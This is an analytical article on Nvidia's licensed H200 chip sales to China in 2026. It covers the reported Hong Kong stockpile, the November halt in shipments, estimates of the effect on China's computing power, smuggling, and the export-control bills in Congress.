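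Nvidia could have afforded this. At $6,750 each, 478,000 chips would be worth $3.2 billion on its books before any tariff, and the company held $31.6 billion of inventory in July. The difficulty is the 25 per cent tariff, which Nvidia would have owed when the chips passed through the United States:

| Assumed customs value | Duty on 478,000 chips | Cost of the stock including duty |
|---|---|---|
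| $10,000 | $1.2 billion | $4.4 billion |
| $27,000 | $3.2 billion | $6.5 billion |

Nvidia would have had little reason to pay more than a billion dollars in non-refundable duty on chips without a completed sale, knowing that Beijing was refusing large imports. Shipping directly from Taiwan to Hong Kong would have avoided the duty, but BIS kept the presumption of denial for that route.

If Nvidia had owned the chips and concluded that it could not sell them, it would have had to write them down. A charge of $4.4 billion would have cut its gross margin for the quarter by 3.8 percentage points, but Nvidia reported a margin of 74.8 per cent, above its forecast of 73.5 to 74.5 per cent. So it took no charge of that size before 25 October, which means that either it did not own most of the chips or it expected to sell them to someone.

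Distributors and server makers could also have owned the stock, but this is much less likely than consignment. BIS had licensed companies such as Lenovo and Foxconn, and Foxconn is Taiwanese, so Nvidia might have counted sales to it as sales outside China. But 478,000 chips at $27,000 each would have added $12.9 billion to Nvidia's revenue. Subtracting that and the $2.4 billion from its revenue for the quarter to October leaves only about $100.5 billion, well below its forecast for a quarter without China. Its executives would also have misled investors about the size of the Chinese business.

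Sales after Nvidia's quarter ended on 25 October cannot account for the gap either. Their revenue would fall in the next quarter, and Kress told investors that the forecast for that quarter included no licensed Hopper products.

The figure of 600,000 may also be wrong, or may count something other than chips in storage. It equals the full US allowance of eight customers at 75,000 chips each, or of six customers at 100,000. The two sources may have known how many chips Chinese companies had ordered or were entitled to buy for Hong Kong, and Reuters may have understood this as the number in storage. There is no direct evidence of such a mistake, but the stock would have had to grow from almost nothing in mid-July to 600,000 by early November, an average of about 5,200 chips a day, while Nvidia's licensed sales came to only about 1,000 a day.

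The revenue figure is more credible because Kress gave it to investors, and securities law penalises companies that misstate their results. The Hong Kong figure comes from two unnamed people. The city may well have held a large stock, since the report is consistent with Beijing's instruction to keep the chips there, but Chinese customers had probably taken ownership of only a small part of it.

### Kress's statement of 17 November

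Nvidia published its quarterly results on 17 November. Jensen Huang had resigned the week before, so Kress, the chief financial officer, was also interim chief executive. Kress told analysts that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China" and that Nvidia's guidance did not include any. Nvidia had no plans at the time for further shipments. AsiaOne reports that Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent.

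Only the first part of the statement, that shipments had ended, was new. Nvidia had left Chinese data-centre computing revenue out of every forecast that year, yet it had sold $2.4 billion of chips in a period covered by one of those forecasts, so a forecast of zero did not rule out continued sales.

Kress's statement also covered less than some of the headlines suggested. She spoke only of licensed Hopper products, not the Vera processor or the RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, but Deccan Chronicle ran Bloomberg's story under the title "Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China". If Beijing let the RTX Pro 5500 in, the reported Chinese orders for it would be worth over $35 billion at list price, more than 14 times the quarter's H200 sales.

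Kress did not say when the last shipment left. Nvidia may have stopped shipping days before the call or several weeks earlier, and the possible causes differ depending on the timing.

### Beijing's refusals

China's restrictions are the best-documented obstacle. Eleven days before Kress spoke, Reuters reported that Beijing had yet to approve large imports. If hundreds of thousands of H200s were already waiting in Hong Kong, Nvidia had little reason to send more. Tom's Hardware reported in August that the city could not power them. Running 600,000 H200s would take up to 420 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers.

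Beijing had been restricting the chip since January, and Nvidia made its largest sales while those restrictions were in force. The government was letting individual companies import batches of about 10,000 chips, and The Information had reported in July that total approvals might approach 200,000. At around $27,000 a chip, another 100,000 sales would have been worth $2.7 billion. If Nvidia had been responding only to Beijing's limits, it would probably have kept shipping small amounts.

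The restrictions could explain a complete stop if Beijing had tightened them again in the autumn, or if the customers with permission already had all the chips they were allowed. Neither Nvidia nor the Chinese government has said that either happened.

### The US rule of 16 November

The US Commerce Department issued its interim rule on remote access the day before Kress spoke. The rule covers chips that Chinese companies use outside China. It also covers shipments to five other countries from which chips might reach China.

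Congress had been pressing for action on this for months. On 31 May the department had issued guidance about a possible loophole that may have let Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries obtain Blackwell chips. At the July hearing, Bill Huizenga, a Republican, asked Kessler why the guidance let Chinese companies keep chips they had acquired through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler answered that companies without a licence should disclose the violation themselves, which Huizenga called "unacceptable", according to AsiaOne. Kessler also told the committee that more regulation of chips and AI was coming, though he did not want to replace the Biden administration's global rule.

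The new rule's reported terms cover routes other than direct shipment from the United States to Chinese companies, so the rule may not explain the halt despite its timing. Direct shipments of H200s would still come under the January licensing policy. Reuters and Bloomberg both treated US permission for those sales as still in place when they reported the halt, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that no further restrictions were needed.

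If anything, the rule should have given Chinese developers that could no longer rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia more reason to buy licensed H200s for Hong Kong or the mainland. One day was also little time for Nvidia to study a new regulation, end a business worth $2.4 billion a quarter and prepare a statement, although the company may have known about the rule in advance.

The rule could have affected the decision indirectly. Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), an article by the Chinese financial news service Cailianshe, lists new US export controls among the uncertainties facing Nvidia, along with management upheaval and pressure on its margins. As Washington tightened enforcement, shipping to the wrong buyer became riskier for the whole company. Nvidia might also have expected some of China's threatened countermeasures against the rule to target its chips. Both motives are plausible, but neither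 Nvidia nor the news agencies have given them as the reason.

### Huang's departure

Huang had lobbied for months to open the Chinese market before the January licensing policy.

Under the new leadership, Nvidia's board created a committee to oversee national security and export controls, Caixin reported on 17 November. Harvey Jones, whom Nvidia had just appointed as its first chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle. Caixin judged that Nvidia's management had become clearly more cautious about China since Huang left.

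Nvidia was also facing questions about its customers elsewhere in Asia. Caixin reported that the US Justice and Commerce departments had investigated Megaspeed, a computing company, in 2024 and would continue to do so. Singapore had also investigated the company. Nvidia's board could reasonably have decided that 2 per cent of data-centre revenue was not worth the additional scrutiny, even if the licences allowed the sales.

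This explanation accounts for the timing better than the other two, and for a complete stop while Chinese companies still wanted the chips and both governments allowed at least some sales. Its weakness is that it rests on a sequence of events and on Caixin's interpretation. Kress did not connect the decision to Huang, and without the date of the last shipment, it is impossible to be sure that the halt came after the resignation.

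### The cost of continuing

There was also a less-noticed commercial argument for stopping. Kress had warned in August that the H200 shipments were reducing Nvidia's gross margin. If the tariff cut the margin on each chip to 50 per cent, the $2.4 billion of Chinese sales would have produced $1.2 billion of gross profit. Without those sales, Nvidia's gross margin for the quarter would then have been about 75.3 per cent instead of 74.8 per cent.

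Half a percentage point of margin mattered more than usual that autumn because Nvidia already expected its margin to fall to between 71 and 72 per cent in the quarter that began in late October. On the August call, it blamed the lower forecast on "extreme pricing conditions in memory". It also expected supply to limit its sales until at least the end of fiscal 2028, in January 2028. The suppliers could sell Nvidia memory for newer chips on which it owed no tariff, instead of memory for H200s.

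On its own, a 50 per cent margin is a better reason to stop making H200s than to stop shipping them. Nvidia would already have paid most of the cost of a finished chip, so a sale at that margin is much better than no sale. If the chips were in Hong Kong, Nvidia would have paid the duty on them too. The margin therefore helps explain why Nvidia might have given up the business easily, but probably not why it did so in November.

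Most likely, Beijing's restrictions had kept the business small and uncertain, and a new, more cautious leadership then decided it was not worth the political risk. There is good evidence from several sources for the effect of the restrictions, but the explanation about the leadership is an inference.

### The fate of the stored chips

The halt left open what would happen to the H200s in Hong Kong. On 14 November, EconoTimes still described them as awaiting shipment, and Kress's quoted remarks three days later did not mention them. The options for the chips depended on who owned them.

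If Nvidia owned most of the stock, it could send the chips to customers in other countries. Kress had said in August that cloud providers were using all the Nvidia computing power they had, so Nvidia could probably have found buyers at some price, though it would have lost the duty it had paid.

Chinese owners had fewer choices. They could wait for Beijing to let the chips into the mainland, or find enough electricity to run them in Hong Kong. The presumption of denial made it hard to sell the chips to another company in China or move them to a data centre in Malaysia.

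The price difference gave everyone involved a reason to get around the restrictions. The university's two cards cost more than twice the $27,000 that Chinese companies had agreed to pay in 2025. Sellers on the mainland were asking more than 20 million yuan for a server with Blackwell chips, which no US licence allowed them to have.

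## Did the sales serve US interests?

By late October 2026 Nvidia had sold an estimated 64,000 to 122,000 H200s to China, and in November it said it had stopped shipping them. Both sides of the argument in Washington had expected far larger sales. Most of the benefits and harms they predicted grow with the number of chips, so the sales probably did little to help or harm US interests. Chips that Chinese companies rented abroad or smuggled in may have mattered more, but there is no reliable public count of them.

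### The case for selling

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave the official argument in the agency's press release on the January rule, saying that H200 sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The ecosystem here means the chips and the software, tools and trained engineers that go with them. Moving code from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's takes work, so a Chinese developer who keeps buying from Nvidia has less reason to switch.

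ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, argued in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) that money Chinese companies spend on H200s does not go to Chinese chipmakers, and that Nvidia can use it to develop its next chips. A ban, it said, would give Chinese chipmakers a market without US competitors. ITIF opposed the 25 per cent charge because it believed the charge worked against these aims.

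Huang made a similar case to two House committees on 1 December 2026. *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) reports that he was Nvidia's chief executive again by then, after a brief absence. In his prepared remarks, he said that restricting US suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected home market in which to grow and spread its standards. *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he compared this to 5G mobile networks and warned against letting the United States "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". In 2025 he had valued China's AI market at $50 billion.

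The administration's answer to the security objection was to sell older chips. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* describes a reported plan to sell chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had earlier defended sales of the H20 by calling it Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. On this view, the United States should protect its lead over China but need not hold China below a fixed level of computing power.

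The plan works only if China buys the chips, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, recognised early that it might not. He said China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing US strategy, according to Bloomberg's report on the January rule (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

### The case against selling

Critics of the sales start from the claim that China's AI developers mainly lack computing power. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 study for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire judges that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, but not in AI hardware. The computing power needed to train a leading model has multiplied by about 4.2 each year since 2018, so a country short of chips falls further behind each year.

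Chinese sources support the diagnosis. The AI developer DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of the Chinese debate, reports that supporters of buying the H200 argue that China will be at a serious disadvantage without it. It also cites a July 2025 *People's Daily* interview, according to which the best chip China could buy was not good enough to train models with a trillion weights. The study identifies that chip as the H200, but in July 2025 it must have been the H20.

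The advantage may also compound. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that more chips lead to better products, which bring in more revenue for research. OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research and the rest to train and run its public models. Carnegie's main point is that a few hundred thousand H200s would matter much less than several million.

By IFP's figures, the H200 has about 32 per cent more computing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C, China's best chip in late 2025, and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth. By computing power alone, a Chinese company could match 100 H200s for training with 132 Huawei chips. The gap is wider in practice because Huawei's software is less reliable, and DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs only 60 per cent as well as the H100. Huawei's larger problem is that it cannot make enough chips, so the critics' case depends heavily on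 how many H200s Nvidia sells.

Critics also dispute that the 910C shows what China can make by itself. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Lutnick that the chip's critical components came from TSMC in Taiwan and from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. His letter cites the analysis firm TechInsights (House Select Committee on China, 2025).

### Civilian buyers and the Chinese military

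US licences exclude military users, but civilian companies do much of the AI work for China's armed forces. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites a study of companies that had won more than one AI-related military contract. Nearly three-quarters were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. Chinese law also requires companies to help military and security organisations, so CNAS considers it unrealistic to expect Alibaba to screen out such customers against the Communist Party's wishes.

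Civilian AI companies work for the US military too. CNAS notes that the Pentagon has contracts worth $800 million with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Advocates of the sales can cite the licence conditions, but BIS has little means of checking those on use inside China.

Unlike the argument about the overall AI race, the argument about military use applies even to small sales, because a cluster of 10,000 H200s could do a great deal of military work. But a military that needs only a few thousand good chips can probably get them from Huawei or from smugglers. Withholding the H200 therefore does more to limit the general quality of Chinese AI, from which the military also benefits, than to stop any particular military project.

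Members of both parties oppose the sales. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said at a hearing on 3 December that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US AI developer Anthropic, also opposes selling powerful chips to China. Like Nvidia, Anthropic has a commercial interest in the question, because it competes with Chinese developers.

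### Estimates of the effect on China's computing power

Researchers published several estimates before any H200s reached China. They all predicted a large effect, but they made different assumptions about how many chips Nvidia would sell and how many China would make.

IFP compared how much computing power the United States and China would each gain from AI chips produced in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 times as much as China if American developers used eight-bit arithmetic, and 49 times as much if they fully used the faster four-bit mode on Blackwell chips. IFP then ran nine scenarios with unlimited H200 exports. It assumed that China would spend what it would have spent on Blackwells and get 70 per cent of the computing power, with up to $15 billion in government subsidies. It also allowed for some smuggling of Blackwells and for cuts in Blackwell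 production to make H200s for China.

In these scenarios, the US lead fell to between 4.0 and 1.3 times with eight-bit arithmetic, and to between 6.7 and 2.1 times with four-bit. (IFP's summary gives the lowest figure as 1.2.)

McGuire multiplied the specifications in Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans by estimates of how many chips each would make. By these estimates, Nvidia made 4.5 million chips in 2025 and would increase output by half each year, while Huawei would make 400,000 in 2025, a million in 2026 and two million in 2027. Even if Huawei made twice as many chips as estimated, they would provide only about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. McGuire calculated that if China also received three million H200s in 2026, it would gain more computing power that year than it could produce itself in any year until 2028 or 2029.

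The three million figure was a scenario, not a forecast. It is more than the roughly two million chips that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered, and McGuire wrote before BIS introduced the 50 per cent cap.

CNAS based its estimate on the cap. It used sales data from the research group Epoch AI, from which it worked out that Nvidia had sold two million H200s worldwide. AMD's MI325X chips added computing power equal to another 97,000. CNAS assumed that 85 per cent of the total went to US users, which was the US share of the world's AI computing power outside China in early 2025. Half of that could go to China:

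(2,000,000 + 97,000) × 0.85 ÷ 2 ≈ 890,000 H200 equivalents

For China's own output in 2026, CNAS averaged two forecasts. SemiAnalysis expected 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, and Bloomberg expected 600,000 plus 100,000 of a newer model, the 910D, which CNAS treated as equal to an H100. On IFP's comparison, a 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H200, which reproduces CNAS's result:

SemiAnalysis: 300,000 × 0.76 = 228,000

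Bloomberg: 600,000 × 0.76 + 100,000 = 556,000

Average: about 390,000 H200 equivalents

The two forecasts differ by a factor of more than two, which their average doesn't show. In March, a second IFP study (Institute for Progress, 2026) estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, about four times China's own output. CNAS put the ratio at a little over two. Their export estimates are nearly the same, so most of the difference must come from their estimates of Chinese production. If CNAS had used only SemiAnalysis's forecast, its ratio would also have been almost four.

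| Study | Chips exported to China | China's own output in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, December 2025 | No limit | 1–2% of US production | US lead falls from 21–49 times to 1.3–6.7 times |
| McGuire, December 2025 | 3 million in 2026 | 1 million Huawei chips | More in one year than China could make until 2028 or 2029 |
| CNAS, January 2026 | 890,000 | 390,000 H200 equivalents | 2.3 times China's own output |
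| Institute for Progress, March 2026 | Up to 1 million | About 250,000 H200 equivalents (implied) | About 4 times China's own output |

CNAS's ceiling of 890,000 H200 equivalents was very close to the roughly 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that official records show BIS had approved by May 2026. The match may be partly luck, because the two figures use different units. But it suggests Washington had licensed roughly as much as its own rule allowed.

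### The estimate with actual sales

The table below replaces CNAS's ceiling with the estimated number of chips sold and keeps its figure of 390,000 for Chinese output.

| What is counted | H200s | Share of China's own output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS's ceiling | 890,000 | 228% |
| Sales by late October, high estimate | 122,000 | 31% |
| Sales by late October, low estimate | 64,000 | 16% |
| On the mainland, if four to six companies had 10,000 each | 40,000–60,000 | 10–15% |
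| Reported stock in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 154% |

The sales added between a sixth and a third to what China was expected to make itself. If China made only 250,000 H200 equivalents, as IFP's March study implies, the sales added 26 to 49 per cent. That is useful for a country short of chips, but far less than any of the studies projected.

The same numbers give a rough update of IFP's estimate of the US lead. If Chinese output is one unit and US output is 21, adding 0.26 to 0.49 units to the Chinese side reduces the lead from 21 times to between 14 and 17 times. With four-bit arithmetic, it falls from 49 times to between 33 and 39. These figures assume unchanged US output and exclude smuggled chips. In IFP's scenarios with unlimited sales, the lead was 6.7 times or less.

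The largest uncertainty is the reported stock of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. Chinese customers had probably paid for only a small part of it. If they got to use all of it, the critics' forecasts would be much more accurate.

Critics had also warned that making H200s for China would take supplies from US customers. CNAS noted that SK Hynix and Micron had sold all their high-bandwidth memory for 2026. The shortage probably mattered little for the chips Nvidia actually sold, because its existing stock of at least 250,000 H200s could have covered them, but it would have been a serious problem if Nvidia had filled orders for two million chips.

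The benefits were small as well. Nvidia's estimated gross profit from China in the October quarter was $1.2 billion, or 1.4 per cent of its total. EconoTimes reports that Nvidia also took a $0.4 billion charge related to the H200 in the first half of its financial year, and that Chinese restrictions had prevented it from selling all the chips its licences covered. The sales can't have made much difference to Nvidia's research budget. The US government collected at most about $820 million in duty, assuming the customs value equalled the sale price.

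### Whether withholding chips helps Huawei

Huang's argument about a protected market is sound in principle, because Chinese chipmakers gain customers when Nvidia is absent. In May 2026 he said Huawei had had a record year, was "flourishing in our absence" and was now exporting its technology, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*.

But Beijing protected the market for most of 2026. It let in only a small number of the hundreds of thousands of chips that Washington approved, so US permission to sell was not enough to take the market back from Huawei.

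McGuire and IFP also reply that production capacity, not demand, limits Huawei's sales. US and allied controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and Huawei also lacks high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, banning the H200 cannot quickly increase its output. Selling H200s would therefore add to China's computing power without replacing Chinese chips.

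Beijing required buyers to justify each import request, so the H200s that got through were mostly ones for which Huawei had no good substitute. They added to China's computing power and probably took few orders from Huawei. That is close to the worst combination for the United States, though the scale was small.

The Chinese government was also already spending heavily on its chip industry. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House committee in January that Xi Jinping had called for "extraordinary measures" in October 2025 and that Beijing had set aside nearly $70 billion in subsidies two months later (Pottinger 2026). H200 sales probably would not have changed this policy. Advocates of the sales can answer that earlier US controls caused it, which also fits the sequence of events since 2022, but reversing the controls in 2026 would not necessarily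 reverse the policy.

The advocates have a better argument about software. IFP acknowledges that a complete ban could push expert developers such as DeepSeek onto Huawei's chips, where they would help fix its software. But the Chinese government had already made DeepSeek work with Huawei, even though DeepSeek owned Nvidia H800s and had access to Blackwell chips through the cloud. DeepSeek failed to complete a training run as a result. IFP concludes that the controls are "past the point of no return" in this respect.

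Some of the critics' predictions were wrong too. McGuire thought China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. When Washington offered the much faster H200, Beijing restricted that as well. The simpler explanation is that Beijing had a real preference for Chinese chips, though it might have been holding out for Blackwell.

### Whether small sales can preserve dependence

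The H200 sales were too small to do much to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software. IFP estimated that 1.46 million H20s, which Nvidia had designed for China, were in use by the end of 2025. The H200s sold equalled only 4 to 8 per cent of that number. Chinese developers who still used Nvidia's software in 2026 did so mainly because of chips they already had or could rent.

Dependence also requires a reliable supply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) predicted in February that the new policy would expand China's "planning horizon", letting companies plan further ahead. A production halt, a restart, changing import rules and another stop followed. This instability would give a developer good reason to make sure its models also ran on Chinese chips.

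In May, Huang said that China had "all the chips they need" and therefore did not need Nvidia's. If he was right, selling more could not have made China dependent. But H200 server prices on the mainland had tripled by October, which suggests that he was wrong about the supply, at least for training.

Large, steady sales might have had more effect. CNAS pointed out that Beijing's ambiguous response to the H200 kept open the option of cutting off imports from the United States once China no longer needed them. If it did, China's dependence would last only as long as Beijing wanted. But even a delay of a few years could be valuable to the United States, and 2026 is not a fair test of that possibility because the large sales never happened.

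### Rented and smuggled chips

The studies mostly concern chips that Chinese companies own legally. Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips located in other countries, and Scott named Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand at the December hearing. US rules had generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips through the cloud, but in November the Commerce Department began to restrict this with its interim rule. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal around Huang.

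US officials suspect Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, of spying for China. Megaspeed is a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia chips. Jensen Huang said that he had not believed she was a spy and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. In late November, however, Blackwell chips turned up in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, according to *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

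At the Senate hearing, Huang told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways from Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) lists the number of chips sold to Megaspeed among the facts he could not recall.

A B200 has about 2.3 times the computing power of an H200, so only 28,000 to 54,000 B200s would match all the H200s that Nvidia sold to China under license. In June, Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that recent news of smuggling and loopholes suggested "vast quantities" of the most advanced US technology had reached China. The testimony is too general to support an estimate of the number of chips.

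Prices suggest that smuggled chips were becoming scarcer relative to demand. In June a server with Nvidia's B300 chips cost about $1 million on China's grey market, nearly double the US list price, which The Next Web (2026) attributed to a crackdown that included Taiwan's first criminal case over AI chip smuggling. By the end of October, sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan, or about $3 million, for a server with Blackwell chips, though the two prices may be for different models.

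Rented and smuggled chips weaken both sides' estimates because they made the US lead smaller than IFP's 21 to 49 times even before the H200 sales, and made those sales a smaller part of China's total supply. Rented and smuggled chips also gave Chinese developers another reason to stay with Nvidia's software. For Washington, renting has an advantage over selling because a US-controlled or allied cloud company can cut off a customer, but an H200 can't be recalled once it is in China.

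### The bills in Congress

Congress considered limits on chip sales before Trump approved H200 sales to China. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to serve US customers before exporting to China and other countries of concern. The Senate passed it, but Congress left it out of the final annual defence bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia, according to Lawfare.

On 19 December 2025 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act. The draft required the government to notify Congress of chip sales to adversaries if the chips were at least as capable as the H20, as Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported. The committee approved the bill on 21 January 2026 with support from both parties. The approved version would have given Congress oversight similar to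 its role in arms sales and banned Blackwell sales to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026).

Opponents of the bill repeated the main arguments for selling, saying that the permitted chips were not the most advanced and that exports kept Beijing dependent on US technology, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supported the bill, told Republicans that the bill would also speed up exports to allies.

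By July the House committee had approved versions of two related bills, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Senators planned to add all three to the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). The allegations about Huang then increased support. On 12 November the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said there was a growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China (The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026).

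Scott, whose approval was the last one needed, agreed on 3 December to attach the three bills to the defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes their terms at that point:

| Bill | Main provisions | Effect on H200 sales |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips; addresses remote access | No ban, but Congress could try to block a licence |
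| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Could help to detect chips that leave the approved site |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking machines; gives allies 150 days to align their controls | None directly |

The Blackwell ban had shrunk from at least two years in January to at least 18 months. It would still be a firmer limit than the January rule, which the administration can change by itself. The 30-day window may be a weak check on licences. If it works like the procedure for arms sales, the president could veto a resolution to block a licence, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override the veto.

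The MATCH Act concerns controls on advanced chipmaking machines. Much of the argument about Huawei depends on whether a shortage of these machines limits Chinese chip production. If it does, tighter controls on them would do more to slow Huawei than any number of H200 sales. Negotiators had softened this part of the bill as well. An earlier version would have banned companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the revised bill would let them do so with US permission.

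Nvidia's position had become less clear. Senator Jim Banks, the Republican who championed the AI Overwatch Act in the Senate, said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill and asked Huang whether he now supported it. Huang had argued against tighter controls in a written statement two days before. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits.

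As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final defence bill, although Bloomberg expected it within days. Congress has passed such a bill every year for more than half a century, so the three measures had a good chance of becoming law. The January rule still allowed BIS to license H200s for China.
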